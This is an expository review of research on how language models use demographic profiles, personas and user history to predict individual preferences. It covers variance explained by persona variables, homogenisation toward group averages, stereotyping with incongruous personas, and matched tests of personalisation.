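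The researchers also collected a separate dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, and at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. This overlap makes it possible to examine how people disagree about identical answers, which most preference datasets don't allow because they have only one annotator per prompt.

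The answers in Community Alignment also differ more from one another. Developers usually sample each answer independently, and Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such answers included at least one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time. When they asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. If all the answers are secular, a religious user's choice among them reveals almost nothing about their religious values.

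The same problem affects prefixes made of example choices. In one test, the researchers placed ten examples before a request, each showing the candidate answer that best fitted a particular value. The examples did little to move the model towards that value when the candidate answers were sampled independently, and worked better when they were written to differ. A long record of a user's choices can therefore be uninformative about a preference the user never had a chance to express.

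### The share of disagreement that follows a description

Differences between regional rankings don't show how much of the disagreement between people a description of them could account for. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated this share for ten datasets in which several people had judged the same texts, for instance by rating how toxic or polite they were. What they call persona variables are mostly demographic facts, though some datasets also include attitudes or behaviour, such as media habits. Their regression has the form

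$$y_{ij} = \beta \cdot p_i + u_j + e_{ij},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating of text $j$. The first term is the part of the rating that the person's attributes $p_i$ predict, $u_j$ is how high or low people in general rate the text, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else. The measure they report, the marginal $R^2$, is the share of the total variance that comes from the first term:

$$R^2_{\text{marginal}} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\beta \cdot p)}{\mathrm{Var}(\beta \cdot p) + \mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

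Persona variables explain between 1.4% and 10.6% of the variance in nine of the datasets. They explain 0.5% in the tenth, where the annotators were volunteers who gave few details about themselves. The researchers also ran a similar regression on how 2,728 Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election, and persona variables explained 71.9% of the variance.

The total variance in the ten datasets includes differences between texts, since an insult gets a higher toxicity rating than a recipe from almost everyone. The election survey has no such differences, because everybody answered the same question. The last column below makes the comparison fairer by leaving out the variance between texts. (It is a calculation from the published figures.)

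| Judgement | Persona variables | Differences between texts | Unexplained | Persona share of disagreement about the same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of online comments | 10.6% | 24.3% | 65.1% | 14.0% |
| Social acceptability | 9.7% | 33.5% | 56.8% | 14.6% |
| Irony | 9.1% | 19.8% | 71.1% | 11.3% |
| Toxicity of tweets | 4.5% | 56.6% | 38.9% | 10.4% |
| Sentiment | 3.6% | 29.3% | 67.1% | 5.1% |
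| Social bias | 3.1% | 72.7% | 24.2% | 11.4% |
| Politeness of emails | 1.4% | 44.0% | 54.6% | 2.5% |
| Presidential vote | 71.9% | – | 28.1% | 71.9% |

Even on this more generous measure, persona variables account for at most about 15% of the disagreement in any of the ten datasets.

Suppose people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, and a label divides them into two equal groups. If the label explains 10% of the variance in their answers (an $R^2$ of 10%), about 66% of one group says yes and 66% of the other says no. Someone who knows a person's label can then guess that person's answer correctly about 66% of the time, compared with 50% without it. The guess would be right 56% of the time at an $R^2$ of 1.4%, and 92% of the time at 71.9%. On a rating scale, an $R^2$ of 10% reduces the typical error by only about 5%.

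Hu and Collier attribute the high figure for voting partly to polarisation, which has made American votes easier to predict from other facts about the voter. How hateful a tweet seems depends more on personal interpretation. The election data also includes attitudes and behaviour, which are probably more closely related to a vote than age or education is. But these extra variables can't be the whole explanation, because the dataset of toxic online comments also includes demographics, attitudes and behaviour, and its figure is only 10.6%.

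The regression probably understates what a description could predict about a particular text, because it gives each attribute one effect across the whole dataset. Suppose that hunters find a joke about hunters offensive and a joke about vegetarians harmless, while vegetarians have the opposite reactions. Both groups have the same average rating, so being a hunter would explain nothing in the regression, even though it determines both ratings. Hu and Collier call the regression a weak baseline, since it also ignores combinations of attributes. However, some of the unexplained variance is inconsistency within one person, which no description could predict.

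They then tested whether six large language models could use the same information to predict each annotator's rating, by placing the annotator's attributes before the text. The gains were modest and uneven. With the attributes, GPT-4's agreement with individual annotators about irony rose from 0.12 to 0.20 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the toxicity of online comments, it fell from 0.24 to 0.20. The attributes helped most with texts on which annotators often disagreed, but only by a little.

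The models did better on survey questions for which the persona variables were more predictive. According to the paper's abstract, a model with 70 billion parameters captured 81% of the variance that a regression trained on people's actual answers could explain. The introduction instead describes the 81% as a share of all the variance in people's answers, which would be a far stronger result. If the abstract is right and a model did equally well on a judgement where the regression explains 10% of the variance, the model would explain about 8%. A model that made better use of descriptions could explain little more unless it found patterns the regression had missed.

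### How the wording of a persona changes the output

A model can also make too much of a description, and how much it does so depends on the wording. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed prompts from 47 earlier papers and identified nine common forms, which combine three ways of introducing a persona with three ways of conveying its demographics:

| How the prompt introduces the persona | How it conveys demographics |
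|---|---|
| Direct instruction: "You are…" | Description: "a Hispanic woman" |
| Third person: "Think of…" | Category and value: a person of gender "female" |
| Interview: questions about identity, with the persona's answers | Title and surname: "Ms. Garcia" |

They tried all nine forms on five open models with 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios, and also answered 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys. (The survey data covered only eight of the groups.)

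For the written texts, the researchers assumed that race and gender alone shouldn't make self-descriptions easy to tell apart. They counted the words that appeared significantly more often for one group than for a white or male reference persona, and measured how much the texts for the same group varied. They also trained a classifier to guess the group from the text. They looked for agreement among several measures because a group's distinctive words aren't necessarily stereotypes. For the survey questions, where real groups do differ, they compared the model's distribution of answers with the corresponding group's.

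The interview format and the use of names led to less stereotyped text, survey answers closer to the real ones, and smaller differences in quality between groups. Texts for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had more distinctive words and varied less than those for other groups. All the prompts were in English, but up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial or ethnic group. Larger models weren't better. OLMo-2-7B performed best, while Llama-3.3-70B, with ten times as many parameters, was among the less effective.

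The survey answers fit the group better when the model is given a surname instead of an explicit label. This suggests that the explicit label made the model exaggerate how distinctive the group was. Names may reduce stereotyping only because a surname is a weaker signal, but without that exaggeration, a weaker signal should have made the answers fit less well.

Names don't always work better, though. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that Giorgi and colleagues (2024) got better results from explicit attributes than from names. Those attributes included political ideology, which influenced the output most and which a name conveys poorly. A name might therefore work well for a developer who wants to convey only gender and ethnicity, but it is a poor substitute for stating a fact that matters to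 the answer.

In all nine forms, the model has to speak as the persona or about it. The forms show which wordings evoke a crude picture of a group, but not how often that picture would affect an assistant's advice to Ms Garcia.

### Which facts to include

Demographics are still the most common type of information in personas. Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025), in *Using AI for User Representation*, analysed 83 prompts from 27 research articles and counted 150 mentions of facts that a persona should contain, of which 78 (52%) were demographic. Age appeared 16 times, and occupation and gender 11 times each. Goals and needs appeared twice each, and likes and dislikes once.

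By comparison, seven of Hu and Collier's ten datasets had only demographic information about the annotators, which explained between 0.5% and 9.7% of the variance. However, the two findings concern different uses of personas. Most of the prompts that Salminen and colleagues collected create fictional people to help designers imagine their customers, and an age and a job make a character easier to picture. The same template would work poorly for an assistant that has to predict what someone wants.

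Fröhling and colleagues tested how to choose more useful facts. They used the general social surveys of the United States and Germany, along with both countries' samples from the World Values Survey. From each survey they selected 20 questions, half with the most varied answers and half with the least varied. For questions with unordered options, they measured variation by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

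divided by its maximum, where $p_i$ is the share of people who chose option $i$. An even split between yes and no scores 1, while a split of 95 to 5 scores about 0.29. For ordered answers, such as those from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", they used a measure that also takes into account how far apart the answers are.

Six Llama and Qwen models then predicted each participant's answer from a persona made up of five other facts in that person's survey record. The personas improved the predictions overall. With them, the models were more accurate on contested questions than on near-consensus ones, the reverse of the pattern without personas. A model's default answer tends to follow the majority, so it is usually right when nearly everyone agrees. On such questions, a persona has little to add and may lead the model away from the right answer.

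The simplest of six methods for choosing the five facts worked best. It picked the survey items most strongly correlated with the target question. Selecting facts with a random forest, a standard prediction method trained on the same survey, also beat asking the language model which facts would be most useful. The models' choices were also inconsistent. Even the largest Llama model named the same fact as most important in only 58% of repeated runs.

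A developer can calculate these correlations only from other people's answers to the same or a similar question. Surveys provide such answers, but an assistant's users ask new questions all the time. A provider could look for correlations in other users' choices on related requests, though this might raise privacy concerns. The study also didn't test five random facts or every available fact, so it doesn't show how much better careful selection works than either.

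Another limitation is that Fröhling and colleagues scored the predicted distribution of answers for the whole population, not the accuracy of each person's prediction, so better scores don't guarantee better guesses about individuals. Suppose 60% of people answer yes, and a model predicts yes for a random 60% of them. The distribution would match perfectly, but only 52% of the individual predictions would be right. Always predicting yes would be right for 60% of people but would get a worse score.

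Hwang and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Fröhling and colleagues, found that people with the same demographics agreed with one another only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5. They also found that a model given three of a person's past opinions, chosen for their similarity to the question, predicted that person's answer about as well as when it was given demographics, ideology and 16 random opinions combined.

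Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discern the Traits Influencing Your Preferences?*, found a similar benefit from relevance in a small test of personalised recommendations. A four-billion-parameter model read five statements of preference and then chose among four options. It picked the right option 63% of the time when the statements expressed the personality trait the question was about, such as a liking for novelty, and 29.25% when they expressed a mixture of traits. With no statements, it scored 25.75%, about the same as guessing. But the researchers built the questions so that the correct option always expressed the same trait as the relevant statements. Real preferences about travel and furniture, for example, may have no trait in common.

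### Where the model starts from

Even a relevant and accurate description has to shift the model from its default behaviour. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) measured how easily prompts could do this with six small and medium-sized models of the time. They covered 32 dimensions of behaviour, including agreeableness, political liberalism and willingness to let the ends justify the means. Each prompt listed one or more principles for the model to follow, such as the importance of treating people kindly. The researchers then asked the model whether it would say various other statements.

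Many models started far from neutral, and most moved further in the negative direction, such as towards being less agreeable, than in the positive. With a single principle, Llama-3-8B moved an average of 0.22 of the full range in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative. Phi-3-mini moved 0.10 and 0.31.

These figures depend on both a model's resistance to change and its starting point, because the index divides each shift by the distance between the two extremes rather than by the distance the model had left to move. Suppose a model gives agreeable answers 80% of the time. If one prompt raises this to 90% and another lowers it to 40%, each has moved the model half of the available distance, but the index is about 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second. A model that is already agreeable will therefore look easier to steer towards rudeness even if it is equally responsive in both directions.

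For a newer measurement of models' starting points, Zhang and colleagues gave the 60 prompts from their survey to 21 models without describing a user. In English, the models' answers leaned almost exclusively towards secular values and self-expression, and covered only 41% of the preferences people had shown. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned more towards tradition and security. A secular user may therefore get a suitable answer even if the model ignores the prefix, but a religious user needs the prefix to have enough effect on the answer.

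### From annotators to an assistant's user

Correlations in annotation data can show that demographics are an unreliable way to predict a person's preferences. If age, gender and education explain 3% of the variance in how people rate the same kind of text, a profile containing only those facts is a poor basis for predicting one person's rating, however fluently a model writes about the group. As the earlier calculation showed, a person's past choices can outweigh a group label. Developers can also use annotation data to decide which facts to collect before they build anything.

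What an assistant's users want is harder to infer. A person who rates the toxicity of a stranger's comment isn't asking for help and has no reason to care about the result. Even people's own statements about what they want are an imperfect guide. In PRISM, the qualities participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the models available or the design of the task might explain the weak correlation.

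A strong correlation also doesn't determine how an assistant should use a fact about a user. Even if a profile predicts someone's vote with 92% accuracy, it doesn't show whether they want a summary of a tax bill to favour their party. They might want the strongest case for the other side.

A fact about a person can also be important even when its average correlation with their preferences is weak. Suppose that one user in ten has high blood pressure, and that this reverses which answer is better for 2 requests out of 100, including the one about coffee. On the other 98, users split evenly for unrelated reasons. Blood pressure would then explain all of the disagreement on those two requests but less than 1% of the disagreement across all 100, even in an analysis that let its effect vary by request.

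## Whether a profile yields the individual or the group average

If age, education and occupation explain only a small part of how people differ, a model that knows these facts about a user can do little more than guess what such people typically think. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a demographic profile has a worse effect, leading a model to replace the user with a group prototype and become more accurate on average by erasing what sets the user apart.

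The study drew 1,000 respondents from *WorldValuesBench* (2024), a benchmark built on the World Values Survey, which questioned 94,728 people in 64 countries or territories between 2017 and 2022. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions for each respondent, five from each of 11 categories, under three conditions. In the first, the model received no information about the user and answered from its "general perspective". In the second, it received a profile with the user's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status. In the third, it received a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments, in which GPT-5 played the user based on the profile. In one conversation, for example, a 57-year-old Serbian clerk asks which short course would raise his pay fastest.

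### Accuracy and homogenisation

One of Zhong and colleagues' two main measures, value alignment accuracy, is the correlation between the model's 55 answers for a user and the user's own 55 answers, averaged over all users. A value of 1 would mean that the model's answers rise and fall from question to question exactly as each user's do.

The homogenisation rate measures how often the model's answers are more typical of a group than the person's own. The group centroid $c_g$ consists of the median human answer to each question in demographic group $g$. If $m_u$ is the model's set of answers for user $u$ and $h_u$ is the person's own, the rate is the share of users for whom

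$$\|m_u - c_g\| < \|h_u - c_g\|,$$

where the bars stand for straight-line distance. The researchers calculate this for each of the six attributes in the profile and average the results.

Suppose three people in one group answer a single question on a scale from 1 to 10. Ana answers 2, Ben 5 and Cara 9, so the centroid is 5. A model might answer for them in any of these ways:

| Model's answers for Ana, Ben and Cara | Homogenisation rate | Average error |
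|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 8 | 67% | 1.0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 67% | 2.3 |
| 6, 5, 4 | 67% | 3.0 |
| 1, 5, 10 | 0% | 0.7 |
| 9, 1, 1 | 0% | 6.3 |

In the first three rows, the model's answers for Ana and Cara are closer to 5 than their own answers are. Ben can't count as homogenised because he is already at the centroid. But the first model's answers still show who is high and who is low, the second model gives everyone the same answer, and the third reverses Ana and Cara. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because the fourth model slightly exaggerates real differences while the fifth is wrong.

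The researchers compare each model's rate with a human baseline of about 50%, which they get by using another person from the same group in place of the model. Almost any group would give this figure, because if two members are picked at random, each is equally likely to be closer to the centre.

A model could also exceed 50% by giving everybody moderate answers, whatever their profile. To test whether demographics mattered, the researchers ran a permutation test, shuffling the group labels 10,000 times, so that a 25-year-old might be labelled a pensioner, and recalculating the rate each time. They call the real rate significant if it is higher than 95% of the shuffled rates. The z-score is how many standard deviations the real rate is above the average shuffled rate.

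| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career / investment dialogue | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
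| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles raised accuracy for five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27, and lowered it for the two smallest. In the same five models, homogenisation was significant for all six attributes. The larger Llama and Qwen models were both more accurate with profiles and more homogenised than the smaller ones. Zhong and colleagues call this combination the alignment-homogenisation paradox.

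Models with poor default answers gained the most. The five models that improved started between 0.336 and 0.584 and all finished between 0.605 and 0.617, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.599 without any user information. Part of the gain may also come from the instructions, since the profile prompt asks for answers that suit a particular user and the baseline prompt doesn't. Giving each model a randomly chosen user's profile would show how much the correct user's facts contributed.

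Accuracy can be this high without any information about the user because it is measured across questions. Most people value their family and disapprove of theft, so one standard set of answers will correlate with almost everybody's. Leaving answers on their original scales adds to the correlation, because even people who always choose the middle option give higher numbers on a ten-point scale than on a four-point one. Testing whether a model can tell users apart requires correlating its answers with people's answers across users on a single question.

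### A best guess is also close to the average

To get as close as possible to each person's answers, a forecaster who knows only the six facts in the profile should predict roughly the average answer of people with those facts. With 55 questions, such predictions would nearly always be closer to the centroid than the person is, so the homogenisation rate would approach 100%. If the forecaster instead answered like a randomly chosen member of the group, the rate would be about 50%, the same as the human baseline, but the expected squared error would double. Accuracy and homogenisation can therefore rise together. A survey simulation should answer like randomly chosen members because it has to reproduce the spread of opinion, while an assistant with one user and no other information does better by predicting the average.

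The permutation test doesn't settle the matter either, because a good forecaster's answers would also be closer to the real group's centroid than to a shuffled one. The z-scores suggest how much of the homogenisation depends on demographics. GPT-5.1's average z-score was 5.43. If its shuffled rates varied about as much as expected for 1,000 independent users, its rate was only about seven points higher with real groups than with shuffled ones, and would still be over 70% with shuffled groups. Qwen2.5-7B had a rate of 69.4% but an average z-score of only 1.66, and three of its six attributes were significant. Most of the excess over 50% may therefore come from answers that are moderate by the standards of the whole population.

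In an appendix, Zhong and colleagues report two measures that help more. One, the variance ratio, divides the spread of the model's answers within a group by the spread of the human answers. With profiles, it was between 0.49 and 0.75 for six models and 1.04 for QwQ-32B. A good forecaster would again produce a low ratio. If a profile explains 10% of the variance in people's answers, the best predictions have a standard deviation about 0.32 times that of the answers.

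Bias amplification, however, can distinguish a best guess from a stereotype. It divides the distance between the model's typical answers for two groups by the distance between the groups' real centroids. A good forecaster should score about 1, and a higher score means that the model exaggerates group differences. With profiles, five models scored above 1: Llama-3.1-70B (1.03), Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 (both 1.40), Qwen2.5-72B (1.46) and QwQ-32B (1.77). GPT-5.1 pulled four fifths of users towards their groups but scored 0.95, so it didn't exaggerate group differences. QwQ-32B exaggerated them most, although its homogenisation rate was lower than GPT-5.1's. The evidence of stereotyping is most convincing for Qwen2.5-7B, because the profile led it to exaggerate group differences and also made it less accurate.

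Suchecki and Florès (2026) tested the best-guess explanation directly in *Answering the persona, not the person*. They built 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey and had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions in character. Each persona contained 31 facts, 21 of them the respondent's own ratings of values such as tradition or adventure. They then used regression to estimate the expected answer for each profile.

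The 31 facts explained 19.2% of the variance in people's answers. A forecaster who always reported the expected answer would produce only that much variation between profiles. The profiles produced variation equal to 61.7% of the human variance for Gemini and 46.8% for GPT-5-mini, two to three times as much. Some of the excess could arise because the models had to choose a single option. If 60% of one group and 40% of another say yes, a forecaster who always gives the likelier answer will say yes for everyone in the first group and no for everyone in the second, even if the forecaster's estimates for both groups are correct.

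That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also gave weight to the wrong facts. Values accounted for more than half of the predictable variation in Gemini's answers and about 70% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third in people's. The regression's expected answers correlated 0.44 with respondents' actual answers, while the models' answers correlated only 0.28 and 0.26. The models' answers were closer to a group average than to the person's own, but the models also estimated that average poorly. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question again didn't restore the missing individual differences. Its answers varied between runs by only 12% as much as people with similar profiles differ from one another, and random variation contains no information about a particular person.

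### Farther from the group, but no closer to the person

Homogenisation was lower for all seven models after a dialogue than with a profile. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a compact list of facts triggers a group prototype more than the same facts scattered through a conversation, because in conversation they appear among details about the individual. They recommend that assistants accumulate a history of interactions instead of demographic labels.

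The accuracy figures don't support this recommendation. GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate fell from 80.8% to 32.4%, but its accuracy fell too. It scored 0.613 with a profile, 0.584 with no information, 0.574 after the investment conversations and 0.539 after the career ones. Its answers became less like the group's but no closer to the individual's. The career conversations produced both the lower homogenisation rate (20.7%, against 44.1% for the investment ones) and the lower accuracy. In four of the seven models, both kinds of conversation led to less accurate answers than no information.

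This isn't surprising, because GPT-5 wrote the user's lines from a demographic profile, so any other details in them were invented and contained no evidence about the real respondent. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3.1-8B predicts how much confidence the Serbian clerk has in elections. With the profile, it picks a middle option. After the investment conversation, it picks "a great deal", even though its explanation rates his confidence as "none at all". Mistakes like this can move an answer away from the group centroid just as knowledge of the individual can.

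The profile and dialogue prompts differ in their instructions as well as in the information they provide about the user. The profile prompt includes an instruction to tailor the answer to the user, while the dialogue prompt includes an instruction to adopt the user's perspective and the line "Assume you are me". In effect, the comparison is between a user persona given as a list and an assigned persona inferred from a conversation. Testing both kinds of information with the same instruction would show which difference mattered.

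In a test with shortened career conversations, GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate was 85.1% after one turn, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after five. DeepSeek-V3's fell more gradually, from 61.6% to 36.6%, and Qwen2.5-72B's hardly changed. The researchers point out that most of the demographic words come in the first turn, so additional demographic information can't explain the later drop. They think the increasing individual detail is the likelier cause. But only the five-turn conversations were complete, and without accuracy figures for each length, it's unclear whether the additional turns made GPT-5.1 more or less accurate.

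Centroid pull, another measure from the appendix, conflicts with the low rate. It is the model's distance from the centroid minus the person's, averaged over users, and for GPT-5.1 after dialogue it was −5.47. On average, the model's answers were still closer to the centroid than people's, although this was true of only a third of users. For both figures to hold, the model's answers for that third would have to be on average at least 17 units closer to the centroid than the users' own, whereas the largest average pull for any model with profiles was 9.2.

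The researchers also used 80 real conversations from PRISM. Three of the four models they tested gave answers significantly farther from the group centroids after reading the conversation than after reading a profile. This shows the effect isn't limited to users invented by GPT-5. But the test measured only distance from the groups, so it has the same ambiguity as the toy example.

The same problem affects a small experiment on memory. Zhong and colleagues expanded the profile they gave GPT-5.1 with statements based on each user's own survey answers, such as that the user strongly values family. Homogenisation rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They take this as a warning that stored values can act as further demographic labels. But in the toy example, answering 4 for Ana and 8 for Cara also counts as homogenisation, even though both answers are fairly accurate. The change in accuracy would show whether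 the statements had helped.

### Real evidence about the individual

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) gave four models a person's own Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as that person. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions over the models' default answers or general population tendencies. Predictions were best for people who scored near the middle of a trait's range. For people with very high or low scores, the predictions often stayed near the centre or were accurate at only one end. Since most people score near the middle, a model can have a low average error even if the posts add nothing to its predictions.

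Posts may simply reveal little about personality. Survey answers are more direct evidence, and Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, used up to 200 of them per person, also from the World Values Survey. The model then had to pick the statement that matched the person's answer to a new question:

| Method | Correct |
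|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o, demographics only | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o, 50 of the person's answers | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o, 200 of the person's answers | 63.5% |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0% |
| The most common answer among the most similar respondents | 73.7% |

Even with 200 of a person's own answers, GPT-4o did slightly worse than a rule that ignores the person. The last row shows that a simple statistical method could extract useful information about the individual from those answers. A language model can learn to do this too, since a small Llama model reached 73.6% after training on other respondents' data. The comparison isn't quite fair to GPT-4o, because the other methods could use thousands of people's answers to the same questions.

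In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created "digital twins" by giving GPT-4.1 each person's answers to over 500 earlier questions. The twins and their human counterparts then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy, defined as one minus the average error as a share of the scale, was 0.748 with the full record, 0.746 with demographics only, 0.734 with no information and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between twins and their counterparts, calculated across people for each outcome, was 0.197 with the full record and 0.145 with demographics only.

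The full record therefore helped the model rank people but did not bring its answers closer to theirs. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that uses only demographics answers 3 for both, while one with the full record answers 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point for each person, but only the second gives the higher rating to the person who feels less in control. A correct ranking would help an assistant that had to decide which of two users needs more reassurance.

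### Traits that rarely go together

A group average is a defensible guess when the model has no other information about the person, but it is harder to defend when the prompt specifies that the person disagrees with the group. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) studies "incongruous" personas, in which one trait makes another less likely, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. In the survey data used in the paper, 44.5% of Americans who called themselves liberal or conservative held at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side.

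They selected 60 stances on politics, race and gender that divided liberals from conservatives, Black from white respondents, or women from men. Each prompt described a person by a stance, either alone or with one of the two group labels, and asked a model for statements that this person would agree with and others wouldn't. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the stance or its opposite. Its judgements agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,200 statements.

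| Topic | Stance alone | With a typical label | With an untypical label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

Averaged over the three topics, the seven models' statements supported the stance in the prompt 9.7 points less often with an untypical label than with a typical one. On politics, adding the label lowered support by almost 16 points compared with the stance alone, so the models followed an explicit statement of the person's opinion less often when the prompt also gave the person's party leaning. This can't be explained as a best guess, because the prompt already stated the opinion. In terms of the earlier Bayesian calculation, the label outweighed evidence that should have been decisive.

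Part of the effect may come from the request for statements that others would disagree with. A model could respond to this by writing something typically liberal. The personas were also assigned to the model rather than describing a user, and the models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are several generations old. GPT-3.5 had almost no difficulty with atypical combinations on race and gender, but on politics its rate still fell from 100% to 83.5%. It also wrote the least varied statements of all the models, and a model like this could pass the test while giving every liberal who supports military spending the same two or three reasons.

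### Flattened groups in free text

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared free-text answers from four models with those of 3,200 American participants. They covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, and collected 100 answers per group for each question. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others as they imagined a member would.

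For several identities, the models' answers resembled the outsiders' imitations more than the insiders' own accounts, most consistently for nonbinary people and people with impaired vision. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border. The researchers' explanation is that online text rarely identifies its author, so a model learns about a group largely from passages that name the group, many of which outsiders may have written. They found no such effect on more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

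The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Models answering as nonbinary people often described how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored. Real participants' answers were more complicated, and one participant uses both "he" and "they".

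Wang and colleagues attribute this flattening to how models are trained, because the usual loss function rewards the more likely text. This doesn't quite describe the loss function alone. If 70% of comparable texts express one view and 30% another, the loss is lowest when the model gives them those same probabilities. Preference tuning is another possible cause. Liu, Diab and Fried found that models tuned with DPO produced less varied statements than versions of the same models without it. But one of the four models Wang and colleagues studied also gave flat answers, even though its developers had removed alignment-related responses from its tuning data.

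Raising the temperature, a setting that gives less likely words a better chance, didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 had become incoherent but was still less varied than people on three of the four measures. Personal information doesn't seem to be enough either. In the later experiment by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, even though each twin was based on 500 answers.

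Flattening a group to its average distorts a simulated survey, but when an assistant has a single nonbinary user, the pronoun most common among nonbinary people may be the best first guess. That guess becomes harmful if the assistant keeps using it after the user writes something that contradicts it, as models given incongruous personas often did.

### From survey answers to open-ended help

Surveys record each person's own answer, so researchers can check whether a model has moved closer to that answer or only farther from the group average. Few conversation datasets allow this check.

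But a model's survey answers poorly predict what it will write. Liu, Diab and Fried asked their models the original survey questions and compared the answers with the statements the models wrote in character. The stance a model chose in the survey matched the one it could express more reliably in only 51.5% of cases, barely better than chance. Free text can also contain errors that multiple-choice answers can't reveal. For example, GPT-4 could have picked a plausible option on immigration for the person with impaired vision and still have written the sentence about the border.

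Predicting the Serbian clerk's confidence in elections, like predicting a person's vote, doesn't show how an assistant should answer him. None of the 55 questions measures whether he would find the assistant's explanation of how officials count votes useful. Researchers could test whether answers fit the individual by showing people two answers to their own request, one based on their own information and the other on that of someone with the same age, education and occupation. If people preferred the answer based on their own information no more than half the time, the model would have served the group rather than the individual.

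## What changes when only the signs of a user's identity change

To check whether a profile makes an answer fit a person better, researchers need to know what that person thinks or wants. A matched test requires much less information. Researchers keep the request the same, change only one sign of who is asking, and compare the answers. The sign might be a name, a stated identity or a hobby mentioned earlier in the conversation. Any systematic difference between the answers must come from that sign.

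The design is older than language models. In a 2004 experiment cited in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with names such as Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal.

Chatbots are harder to test because they may answer the same request differently each time. In one example from Eloundou and colleagues, ChatGPT was asked for 5 "ECE" projects, which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. It sometimes suggested one kind and sometimes the other, and the proportions differed between two users' names. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the proportions became the same for both names. A single pair of answers is therefore weak evidence, and researchers need many answers to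 many requests.

### When a difference is justified

Some differences are desirable. A model's answer about coffee should change if the prefix mentions high blood pressure. But if its answer to a school science question changes with the user's education, at least one version is probably worse than it should be.

*ConMem* (2026) turns this distinction into labels. A language model compares answers written with and without a stored memory about the user, then labels the change. The change is "utility" if it is relevant, supported by the user's history and goes no further than that history warrants. It is "unnecessary" if the personalisation is mild but irrelevant, and "risk" if it is unsupported, over-generalises, invades privacy or conflicts with other information. If the memory makes no difference, the label is "neutral". A warning about caffeine would count as utility for a user who has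 mentioned high blood pressure, but could count as risk if it were based on a guess from the user's age.

The user's reason for revealing the information also matters. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a student who asks for university recommendations and adds "keep in mind, I am Black" with one who mentions volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The first student probably wants race to influence the recommendations. The second has given no sign of wanting this, and may not be Black.

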